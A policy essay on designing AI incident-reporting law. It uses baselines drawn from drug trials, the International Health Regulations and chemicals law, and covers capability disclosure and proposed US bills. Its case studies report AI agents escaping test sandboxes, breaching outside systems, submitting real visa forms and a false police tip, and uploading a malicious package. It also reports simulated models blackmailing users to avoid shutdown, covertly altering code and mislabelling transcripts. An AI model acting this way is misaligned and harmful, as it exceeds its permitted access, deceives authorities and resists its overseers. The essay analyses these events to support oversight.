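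The objection holds against a statute that simply copies the criterion into law, but not if the legislature or an agency does the estimating in advance for whole classes of event. In the example, the official could calculate from her estimates alone, before any breach had taken place, that the reporting rule was worth 1.05 a year. A drafter can follow the same reasoning without numbers by asking whether each class of event would be much more common if safeguards were weaker than people think. If so, the statute names the class in observable terms, and the developer only has to check whether such an event has occurred. Arnold and Llerena don't say whether they intend their criterion as a guide for drafters or as the legal test. It works much better as a guide, and their request for rulemaking authority to refine the scope fits that reading.

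A rule that defines reportable incidents by class will require reports of some events from which the agency learns nothing, such as an escape through a flaw it has known about for years. It will also miss strange events that fit no class on the list, unless the statute adds a test for unexpectedness.

### Officials who start from different beliefs

Itti and Baldi stress that surprise is relative to the observer: the same data can astonish one person and bore another. That is awkward for a law, which has to apply whoever holds office. Three officials who agree on the likelihoods in the example but begin with different beliefs would respond to the same three breaches like this:

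| Starting belief that containment is unreliable | After one breach | After two | After three | Report that leads to the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | The second |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% | The first |
| 60% | 94% | 99% | Over 99% | None, as she has already ordered it |

No single report is the most valuable for all three. But each breach multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor of 10, and a drafter can use that number without knowing who will be in office. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) gives this a general basis. It shows that any measure of the information in an experiment that meets certain minimal requirements is equivalent to a measure of how much the experiment's likelihood ratio varies. A reporting rule should therefore favour events that are far more likely under one view of the risk than under another.

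The table also shows that repeated reports do not always lose their value, because the second report matters most for the sceptic who began at 1%. Together, the reports narrow the gap between the sceptic and the most worried official from 59 percentage points to about 9. Arnold and Llerena count this among the main benefits of reporting, since real incidents can help settle political as well as factual disagreements about AI.

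Choosing incidents by what they teach only works if people agree on the likelihoods, and after July they may not. One official might see the Hugging Face breach as strong evidence that OpenAI's containment was poor. Another might think that any hacking test run without the usual safety filters would eventually end this way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and there is little to learn. A short notice can't resolve that dispute, but more details might. Arnold and Llerena list relevant questions, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether the prompts and incentives pushed the agents towards escaping. Some of the questions come from the AI researcher Stephen Casper.

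### Routine events and base rates

Selecting reports for the information they provide leaves out ordinary events, which still need to be counted. The official's 50% and 5% depend on such counts. The 80-odd losses of control alleged in California's complaint against OpenAI are hard to interpret without the number of test runs, because that many would be alarming in a thousand runs but might be impressively few in ten million. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes this concern furthest. It treats incidents somewhat as epidemiologists treat cases of a disease, and proposes extending the EU's reporting duty to all types of incident, sorted by a common classification, so that analysts can see when one type is starting to spread.

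If developers report only surprising incidents, an official who treats the reports as a representative sample will think the technology is more erratic than it is. She can correct for this if she knows what kinds of incidents the reporting rule excludes and roughly how many there are.

The objection is right that counts are needed, and the mathematics of information value supports it. Suppose a developer normally has five minor containment failures a quarter, and the official wants to know whether the rate has doubled to ten. If the failures occur independently, a quarter with twelve of them is about 28 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal one. That is stronger evidence than the breach in the earlier example, even though none of the twelve failures would have deserved its own report.

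The objection goes too far in asking for an incident report on each event. A developer could instead send the numbers of failures and test runs on a fixed schedule. Arnold and Llerena already favour periodic reporting and would let companies combine and anonymise reports. The agency would still have to define a minor failure and keep the definition fixed. Otherwise, a rise from five failures to twelve might only mean that the developer had started counting differently.

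## Unexpected events

Requiring developers to report unexpected events could catch failures that no legislator has thought to name. But Arnold and Llerena don't specify who must find an event unexpected, and what a developer must report depends heavily on that.

### Whose expectations should count

OpenAI's staff had found containment failures in May and early July, so another escape should not have surprised them, though it did surprise the public, which had not heard about the earlier ones. If the reporting requirement depended on what the developer expected, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the breach because its earlier near misses had led it to expect one. A developer that kept having the same failure in private would then have a weaker duty to report it each time.

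Outsiders also can't easily check what a company expected. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models in September. The "or" prevents a company using that phrase from leaving out a concerning event by claiming to have expected it. But OpenAI still decided for itself which events fitted the description.

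The public's expectations would also be a poor test of whether an event is unexpected, because developers would have to report a lot of behaviour that specialists predicted years ago. The government's expectations would fit the purpose of reporting better, since officials act on the reports. But a developer can know only what people have told officials, not what officials believe.

A law can avoid much of the difficulty of deciding whether an event was unexpected by naming a dated document and treating any event that doesn't appear in it as unexpected. The developer, the agency and a court can then all make the same comparison. US rules on drug trials work this way. The international rules on disease outbreaks and the US law on toxic chemicals take other approaches that are also useful to study.

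### Drug trials and the investigator's brochure

A company testing a new drug on people gives the trial's doctors an investigator's brochure, which summarises what the company knows about the drug, including its side effects. US regulations use this brochure as the baseline for which reactions are expected. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* (section 312.32 of the federal drug regulations) requires the trial's sponsor to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an expedited report of any reaction that meets three conditions.

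- The reaction is **serious**. This covers death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity and birth defects, along with other events that a doctor judges could lead to one of these without treatment.
- It is **suspected**, meaning that there is some evidence that the drug caused it.
- It is **unexpected**. The brochure doesn't list it, or doesn't list it at the specificity or severity that doctors have now observed.

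The regulation gives examples of the last condition. The death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes, because it is more severe than either. Inflammation of the brain's blood vessels is unexpected if the brochure lists only "cerebral vascular accidents", the broad term for strokes, because it is more specific. A sponsor therefore can't avoid reporting a specific event by listing only a broad category in the brochure.

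A reaction counts as unexpected until the brochure lists it as occurring with this particular drug, even if the brochure notes that similar drugs have caused it or that the drug's chemistry makes it likely. The older wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) was more direct, and defined "unexpected" as what nobody had previously observed, even if pharmacologists might have anticipated it.

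The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report a reaction to the FDA after determining that it qualifies. If the reaction is unexpected and fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has 7 days from first receiving the information. Each report must identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new one in light of them, so the FDA doesn't have to find patterns by itself. Under the regulation, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm.

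Parts of the FDA's drug reporting rule would not suit AI well. The rule covers near misses poorly, because a reaction that would have killed the patient only in a more severe form does not count as life-threatening. Sponsors also send the FDA many uninformative reports.

### Disease outbreaks and the four questions

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among almost all the world's states, have no equivalent of the brochure. Earlier versions required countries to report three diseases. Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007), in *Global Public Health Security*, describe how the 2005 revision widened the duty to any event that might become an international emergency, which meant that countries needed a way to recognise one. Annex 2 supplies it as a flowchart, reproduced in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, with four questions:

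1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event if the answer to at least two of the four questions in Annex 2 is yes. One of the questions is whether the event is unusual or unexpected, so surprise is never enough by itself, and an event can be reportable without it. Examples in the annex include an unknown cause, cases more severe than usual, an outbreak in the wrong season, and the return of a disease that the country had eliminated.

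A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always counts as "unusual or unexpected", and the country must report it without working through the flowchart. The amended text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) keeps this list. It also adds clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause to the events that officials must always assess using the four questions.

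In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested how consistently officials answer these questions. They invited 193 national focal points, the offices that deal with WHO under the regulations, to judge ten invented events from short descriptions. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 replied. Seven public health experts judged the same events separately, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the seven agreed on it.

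The focal points mostly agreed with the experts on the five events that the experts thought a country should report, with a median agreement of 82%. On the four events that the experts would not have reported, the median agreement was 51%, about what guessing would give. The focal points often wanted to report these events too. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people. Nearly two-thirds of the focal points broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once.

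One of the ten events was the local appearance of a strain of *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that infects hospital patients, with resistance to every available antibiotic. Most participants considered it serious, so whether to notify depended on whether it was unusual or unexpected, and both the officials and the experts were divided. Haustein and colleagues explain that resistance had been rising for years, so one could "somewhat cynically" call the event expected, yet this degree of resistance was still rare. Participants could agree on the facts and still disagree on the answer because some were thinking of the trend and others of the particular case.

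The study may overstate how readily officials would notify in office, because an unnecessary notification in a survey has no consequences for them. Two of the authors also worked for WHO, which funded the study. Half of the ten closest splits on individual criteria concerned the risk of international spread, so unexpectedness was not the most divisive of the four criteria.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* similarly found that the instrument caught 95.6% of the disease events that should be reported, but that only 35.5% of the events it flagged needed a report. The study recommends more prescriptive criteria for what counts as unusual that still leave room for unknown threats. Both studies treat the unnecessary reports as tolerable while few notifications arrive. The same would hold for AI, where only a handful of companies would file.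 But an AI company that is unsure whether to report its own failure has much more reason than a survey respondent to stay silent, so the result might be too few reports rather than too many.

### Chemicals and what the agency already knows

Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, whether a company must report a risk depends partly on what the regulator already knows. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company is excused only if it actually knows, rather than assumes, that the EPA already has adequate information.

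This means the company doesn't have to guess what officials believe, because it needs to know only what they have received. If it is unsure whether they have received the information, it can't rely on the exception. The exception covers information rather than types of event, so as worded, a second accident of a familiar kind is new information that the company would have to report if it met the risk standard. Under the drug rule, by contrast, a second reaction of a kind now listed in the brochure would no longer need an expedited report.

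| Rule | Baseline | What else the event needs | Who decides at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trials | The investigator's brochure | It is serious, and there is evidence that the drug caused it | The sponsor |
| Annex 2 | No document, except for listed diseases; what is usual for the disease, place and season | A yes to at least one other question | National officials |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | What the EPA already has | It indicates a substantial risk of injury | The company |

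### A baseline for AI

Frontier developers already publish documents similar to the brochure used in drug trials. A system card, issued with a model, describes the model's abilities, its known faults and the tests it went through. Some developers also write risk reports about their models. Under a rule modelled on drug trials, an event would be unexpected if its kind or severity did not appear in the developer's system card or risk report. Arnold and Llerena don't propose this analogy with medicine.

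A developer can compare an event with the model's card within days, because the comparison requires only the card's text and a description of what happened. The developer doesn't have to work out what the model intended or estimate catastrophic risk. Unreleased models may have no card, but the drug rule suggests a substitute. When a trial has no brochure, the rule uses the risk information in the trial plan instead. Before a model's first internal use, a developer could similarly write down what it expects to go wrong. If it wrote nothing, every event above a minimum level of seriousness would count as unexpected.

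A reporting requirement for unexpected events needs a minimum severity, because models often behave unexpectedly and most of these events are trivial. Under Arnold and Llerena's wording, any unexpected event would qualify. A drafter could follow the drug rule and require that the event also be serious, but set the threshold for seriousness lower than injury. It might be enough that an agent affected a computer system outside its assigned task.

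### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form.

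The State Department said separately that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the practice form and the visa applications as the same episode. They probably are, although *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not identify the agency that received the form.

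The police tip came from a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted the page's form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

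On 18 July, an Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department gave these dates to CBS News for *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anybody.

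It is debatable whether these events were unexpected, because by October Anthropic had published a fair amount about similar failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic identified two recurring faults behind its cybersecurity incidents: a tendency to disregard evidence that the model was on the real internet, and a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

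Those descriptions, read broadly, could cover everything in the October report. For example, a model that files a real visa application because the practice form didn't load is pursuing its task too narrowly, on a website it should have left alone. But the drug rule requires specificity, and by that standard the October events were unexpected because they differed in kind from the earlier ones, even though Anthropic considers them much less serious. The July incidents involved breaking into systems, while in October the models sent false or meaningless content through forms that anyone can use. Neither of the earlier descriptions mentions false statements to the authorities.

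It is less clear how specifically to define "the same kind." A commentary published by O'Reilly discusses Anthropic's earlier model card for Claude 4, which noted that the model might contact the police. That warning concerned a model reporting conduct it had assessed as wrongdoing. The Philadelphia model had made no such assessment and was filling in a box. I would not count the older warning as covering the tip, but a statute can't rely on one person's judgment, so the statute or an agency's guidance needs worked examples like the ones about livers and strokes in the drug rule.

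Whether an event counts as unexpected also depends on the date of the baseline. The model sent the false tip on 18 July, 12 days before Anthropic's first disclosure, but Anthropic found it two months after that disclosure. The visa applications are harder to place because sources disagree about when they were sent. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, says all 20 were sent between May and August 2026. PJ Media reports that, according to a State Department official, 19 arrived in August 2025 and one in May 2026. If the official is right, the 19 went unnoticed for about a year, and the last one repeated a failure that nobody had yet found.

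The fairest baseline is probably the document in force when the event happened. Otherwise a developer that discovered an embarrassing event could add it to the card and then treat it as expected. Developers also have to look for unexpected events before they can report them. Anthropic found most of these cases through a review of transcripts it began in July. The drug rule requires sponsors to promptly review all the safety information they receive, and a reporting trigger for unexpected AI events would need a similar duty.

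### When a prediction comes true

Developers have already predicted some of the worst things their models might do. In simulations, Anthropic observed models blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. In later experiments, agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. Anthropic calls these early warning signs and stresses that they are not real-world incidents.

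If a model then blackmailed a real employee, the developer's lawyer could say that the company had expected this and had published a paper about it. By the drug rule's standard, the blackmail would still be unexpected, because an effect that people have only predicted counts as unexpected until it occurs with the drug in question. Officials would also learn from the event that the behaviour happens outside a scenario built to provoke it, which many people had doubted.

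After the first case of blackmail by an AI system, further cases would be expected, but they would still be serious enough to report. The International Health Regulations address this problem by listing smallpox as a disease that countries must always report, even though it is well known. Arnold and Llerena treat model theft and loss of control in much the same way. A requirement to report unexpected events works best alongside a short list of events that must always be reported.

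### Slow deterioration

A failure can also get worse so gradually that it never surprises anyone. Suppose a developer's agents escape their test environment five times in one quarter, and the number grows by 20% every quarter. After two years, there are more than 21 escapes a quarter. Yet no quarter looks much worse than the one before, and the system card has listed each kind of escape from the start.

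Whether the developer must report the increase depends on the baseline. If the rule requires a report when the number rises by half compared with the previous quarter, the developer never has to send one. If the comparison is with the original five, it must report in the third quarter after the first, when the number passes eight. The drug rule works the second way, requiring sponsors to report any clinically important increase in the rate of a serious suspected reaction over the rate listed in the protocol or brochure, even if the reaction itself is already known.

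An AI rule could require developers to report failures that happen more often than expected, but only if system cards gave expected rates. A card that says a model "may sometimes" ignore a restriction doesn't provide a rate to compare against. The developer would have to state how often it expects the failure, for instance per thousand test runs, and keep the original figure on file when it revises the card.

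### Listing every failure in advance

A developer could file fewer reports by adding more warnings to its system card. One sentence warning that the model may take unintended actions on any system it can reach would cover the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the police tip. Drug companies face the same temptation, but a long list of side effects can put off doctors and patients. Warnings in a system card probably put off fewer customers.

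Longer lists can help officials. If a developer responds to the rule by thinking harder about what could go wrong and publishing the results, officials gain information before any event has happened. Arnold and Llerena worry that a duty that applies only after a risk assessment encourages companies to skip the assessment or do it badly. A written baseline instead rewards companies for doing the work, although it also rewards them for padding their lists.

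The drug rule's restrictions would remove most of the benefit of padding. A listing would count only if the developer had observed the event in that model, described it specifically, and stated its severity. Developers could keep predictions in the card, but these would not excuse them from reporting the events. The restrictions seem reasonable because developers claim to know little beforehand. PBS quotes Anthropic as saying it tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of".

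### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it would affect anyone deciding afterward whether an event had been unexpected.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a possible example, a model that uploaded a malicious software package to the real internet while insisting to itself that it was in a simulation. The article argues that such a system "is not behaving unpredictably", because it was following its instructions on a false premise. This explanation is persuasive, but explaining the upload afterwards is different from having predicted it. A developer could use the same reasoning to call almost any failure expected once its engineers had found the cause.

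A dated baseline reduces hindsight bias because people can check what was written before the event instead of relying on memory. Some bias remains because someone has to judge whether a general phrase covers a particular event, and knowing about the event makes the phrase seem to fit better. An agency could ask a reviewer who hasn't heard about the event to read the document and write down what it covers.

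The possibility of lawsuits gives a developer some reason to report an event as unexpected. If it instead tells the regulator that it expected the event, and so owed no report, an injured party can ask why the developer did nothing to prevent it. Hoefer observes that incident records could help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from novel ones. A report made at the time might therefore support a company's later argument that a failure was novel.

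### Retiring familiar events

The first few reports of models submitting real forms during tests would show officials that test environments leak in this way and that developers can take months to notice. A fiftieth report would probably add very little, and an agency with the rulemaking power that Arnold and Llerena propose could take such events off the list.

Under the drug rule, much of this happens automatically when a reaction is added to the brochure. That is efficient, but a similar rule for AI would let a developer stop reporting a failure by adding it to its own card. It would be safer to require the agency's approval before a listing exempts the developer from reporting. The health regulations show the risk of making changes too hard. Countries adopted the present flowchart in 2005 and agreed the amendment on unexplained respiratory disease in 2024, more than four years after Covid-19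 appeared.

An agency can keep tracking a type of event after it stops requiring individual reports. The FDA can require safety reports in a different format or at a different frequency, and a sponsor can propose a change and adopt it if the agency agrees in advance. An AI agency with the same power could replace individual reports of accidental form submissions with a quarterly count, and require individual reports again if the count rose or if a model did something more harmful with a form.

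## Signs of advanced capability in biology and cyber

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report information about advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cyber, even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a developer might build a copy of a power company's network and find that a new model can break into it when asked. Even if the model followed its instructions, stayed inside the test environment and harmed nobody, officials would probably want to know, because someone might one day use a similar model to attack a real network.

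US law mostly doesn't require anyone to report signs of advanced capability in biology and cyber. According to Merken and Scarcella, no broad federal requirement covers "alarming new capabilities" that have not yet caused concrete harm. The October guidance on control incidents doesn't cover them either because, as Hoefer explains, it concerns only uninstructed actions.

### The value of a head start

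The main reason to report a dual-use capability, an ability that has legitimate uses but could also help cause serious harm, is to give other people time to prepare. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, drawing on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry and research. They point out that the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so many others, including some who are careless or hostile, may later be able to build what only the richest developers can build this year.

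The head start lasts only while hostile actors don't know that the capability exists or have no access to a model that has it. They can gain access through theft, an open release of the model's weights, or a rival's progress. If a law requires reports only after harm occurs, the first report will come after the head start has ended.

These reports would be useful because officials could act on them. They could find out whether other models of similar size have the same ability, press the developer to guard the model against theft, or ask DNA manufacturers to screen their orders more carefully. In cyber, they could also use the model for defence, since a model that can find weaknesses in software can help people repair them. This seems somewhat less useful in biology, where defences such as new vaccines take longer to develop and the model may help less in developing them.

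### Is a capability an incident?

A model may have had a capability for months before anyone looked for it, so a law that requires a report within a set number of days of an "incident" needs to count from some other event. The obvious choice is the day someone found evidence of the capability.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a way to treat such a finding as an incident. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would then be an incident. For example, the developer might claim that the model can't help someone with technical skills but no security training exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. If a researcher later showed that it could, the developer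 would report the finding as an incident, with its date and the claim it weakened.

This is close to the written baseline used in drug trials. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can already use, so it would miss a capability that a developer discovered before release, when defenders would benefit most from hearing about it.

There are practical reasons to keep capability findings separate from accidents. On an incident form, developers describe what went wrong and how they fixed it, and for a capability there may be nothing to enter in either field. If an agency counted the two together, thorough testing would look like a rise in accidents. The reports also have different readers, since people who judge a developer's safeguards need to know about an escape, while people who protect hospitals and power grids need to know about a new hacking ability.

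Separate channels have a drawback, because some events belong in both. The July breach showed that OpenAI's containment was weak and that its models could break into a real company's systems. A developer shouldn't be able to report one and leave out the other because it chose the wrong form. One office that accepted both kinds of report, with a short form for each, would avoid most of this problem.

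### How coordinated disclosure would work

O'Brien and colleagues base their three-role design on software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

A **finder** is whoever first has evidence of the capability. The finder will often be the developer's staff, but it could be an outside evaluator such as METR, a government testing team, or an independent researcher experimenting with a public model.

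The finder's report goes to a **coordinator**, an office that collects reports, judges how urgent they are and sends them on. O'Brien and colleagues propose that Congress place it inside the US government. They consider the Bureau of Industry and Security (the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls), the US AI Safety Institute, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and the Energy Department, but don't choose one.

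The coordinator passes serious reports to **defenders**, who can act on them. Defenders include government agencies, the developers themselves, and companies in the affected field, such as DNA manufacturers. A lead agency for each type of risk would run a standing working group, so that the coordinator could alert all its members at once. The most serious cases would go to the President and the National Security Council.

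The law would require developers to report to the coordinator. Independent researchers could report voluntarily to the developer, the coordinator or both, and employees who believed their company was withholding information could report directly to the coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues propose a voluntary scheme as a fallback if Congress refuses to make reporting mandatory for developers.

In a hypothetical case from their paper, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which informs CISA. CISA repeats the test and takes the result to the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security while agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses across several industries. A year later, a hostile state has an equally capable model, but its attacks achieve little.

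In a second case, academic researchers testing a biology design tool before its release find that it could help someone develop a weapon. If the law requires the developer to report, the researchers tell the developer, which then tells the coordinator. If there is no such law and the developer doesn't report the finding, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves. Government laboratories then check the finding, and the lead agency keeps monitoring the tool and others like it as they improve.

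The cyber case ends well partly because every operator installs the repairs within a year, which real operators may not do. O'Brien and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and propose 15 staff with a budget of about $8 million. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67 a year, or a little more than one a week, at $8,000 per report. That looks feasible for sorting reports, but the budget would not cover repeating the tests, so the plan depends on separate funding for government evaluators.

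The hardest part is deciding what is dangerous enough to report. Many of the interviewees said, without prompting, that existing definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much because they fear penalties, or too little because they fear the law won't protect reports that fall outside it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a shared scale like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them by the response they need, from "Track" to "Act". They warn that even with a shared scale, one official might use "high" for 10 expected deaths and another for 1,000.

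### Federal reporting under Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly required developers to report their models' capabilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, described "dual-use foundation models" as models that might make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It required developers of such models to give the government certain test results, which went to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

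In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule to make this routine. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that a company would have had to notify the Bureau each quarter if it planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted. The Bureau would then have sent the company questions. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, the answers would have included the results of red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

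The amount of computing therefore determined who had to report, and developers gave evidence of capability only in their answers. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) criticised the reliance on computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk. But before training begins, a developer knows how much computing it plans to use and can't easily dispute the number, while it is less sure what the model will be able to do.

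Under the proposed rule, companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this every quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. This requirement deserves copying in California. It would remove some of the doubt about what a company's silence means, since a false confirmation is more serious than a missing report.

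The legal basis was weak. The order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that the government had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that an open-ended reporting duty might exceed what that section allows. The rule was still a proposal in AGORA's November 2024 copy, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

His own order of 2 June 2026 instead has the government do the measuring. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to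 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Classified tests are useful because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen. But the tests would make a poor reporting trigger, because a developer can't compare its model with a secret threshold unless officials share it. The designation also depends only on cyber ability, so it would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology. The order creates something like O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator, but for software flaws rather than model abilities. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* describes a clearinghouse that confirms these flaws and prioritizes their repair.

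### What companies have promised

Developers in the Frontier Model Forum have also agreed to share information about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and advanced cyber threats. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the agreement in late 2025 and found it unclear how members were using it. It also found no public sign that xAI, a developer outside the Forum, shared such information with other companies. The agreement commits members to telling competitors, who can check their own models for the same ability but can't, for example, repair a damaged power grid.

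Promises to tell governments were rarer. In the same review, the Institute found one at Anthropic, a weaker one at Google DeepMind, and none at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its "ASL-2 Standard", one level on the company's scale of safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information only if a model had reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This commitment would not apply if the company believed its safeguards were good enough. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Institute that it had set up 24-hour contacts with government agencies for risks such as biology and cyber.

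Companies can rewrite these promises whenever they like, but the form of Anthropic's is useful. It depends on a decision that the company has to make anyway and that leaves a record, so nobody has to interpret "advanced capability" to know that the decision was made. OpenAI made a similar decision in September 2026, when it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber, the highest in its own safety framework.

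A statute could require a report whenever a developer moves a model into a higher risk category under its own published framework. The developer would define those categories, and might define them so that no model ever reached the highest one. So the law would also need to require notice of any change to the categories, and set another trigger for developers whose frameworks have no such categories.

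### The capability triggers in Moran's bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most direct attempt to put capability reporting into federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary designate the models and developers that it covers. Those developers would have to report "reportable activity", which includes attempts to evade oversight and thefts of model weights, but also three kinds of capability:

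- **Cyber.** The model could materially enable or speed up attacks on important software or infrastructure, at a scale, speed or sophistication that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.
- **Weapons.** The model could give people help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they would not otherwise have, again to a degree that could pose serious risks.
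- **AI research.** The model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI, and the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

None of these requires anyone to have used the capability. The bill excludes evasion and similar conduct that a developer provokes in a test, but a capability discovered in testing would still count. This is essential because developers discover most capabilities in testing. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Representative Ted Lieu in July, covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A capability trigger with that exclusion would cover very few cases.

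Moran's triggers are loosely worded. Even Howard's clairvoyant, who knows every fact, couldn't say whether a model "could materially enable" an attack. The weapons clause also doesn't specify what to compare the model with. A model may help a novice much more than a library would, but hardly more than last year's models. The phrase "when unprompted" is odd too, because developers routinely ask models to help with AI research, and a model that did this work very well on request might not qualify.

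Much of this could be fixed without amending the bill. The bill requires the Secretary to issue guidelines within 180 days and to describe the reportable categories clearly, and it allows new categories to be added by regulation. Those rules could include the observable tests needed for a trigger based on information value.

Supporters present the AI Incident Reporting Act as a way to inform the government without controlling developers. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, as saying that officials need "a reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous capabilities.

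Moran is the bill's only sponsor, and its last recorded step was a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the session ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it under the Democratic majorities elected in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects those majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but regards the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a divided government.

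### Ranking the evidence

A rule about capabilities must also specify how much evidence is enough. A good way to compare types of evidence is by the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which ranks them roughly in this order, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What a positive result supports | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model can answer questions or complete short tasks in the field | The tasks may resemble its training material or leave out the practical difficulties |
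| Expert red-teaming | Specialists obtained help that they consider dangerous | The specialists may have supplied skill that a novice lacks |
| Controlled trial | People with the model do better than similar people without it | The numbers may be small and the model old by the time of publication |
| Success on a realistic range | The model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | The simulation may lack alert defenders and the disorder of real systems |
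| Real-world use | The ability works outside a test | It comes late, and investigators may struggle to tell how much the model contributed |

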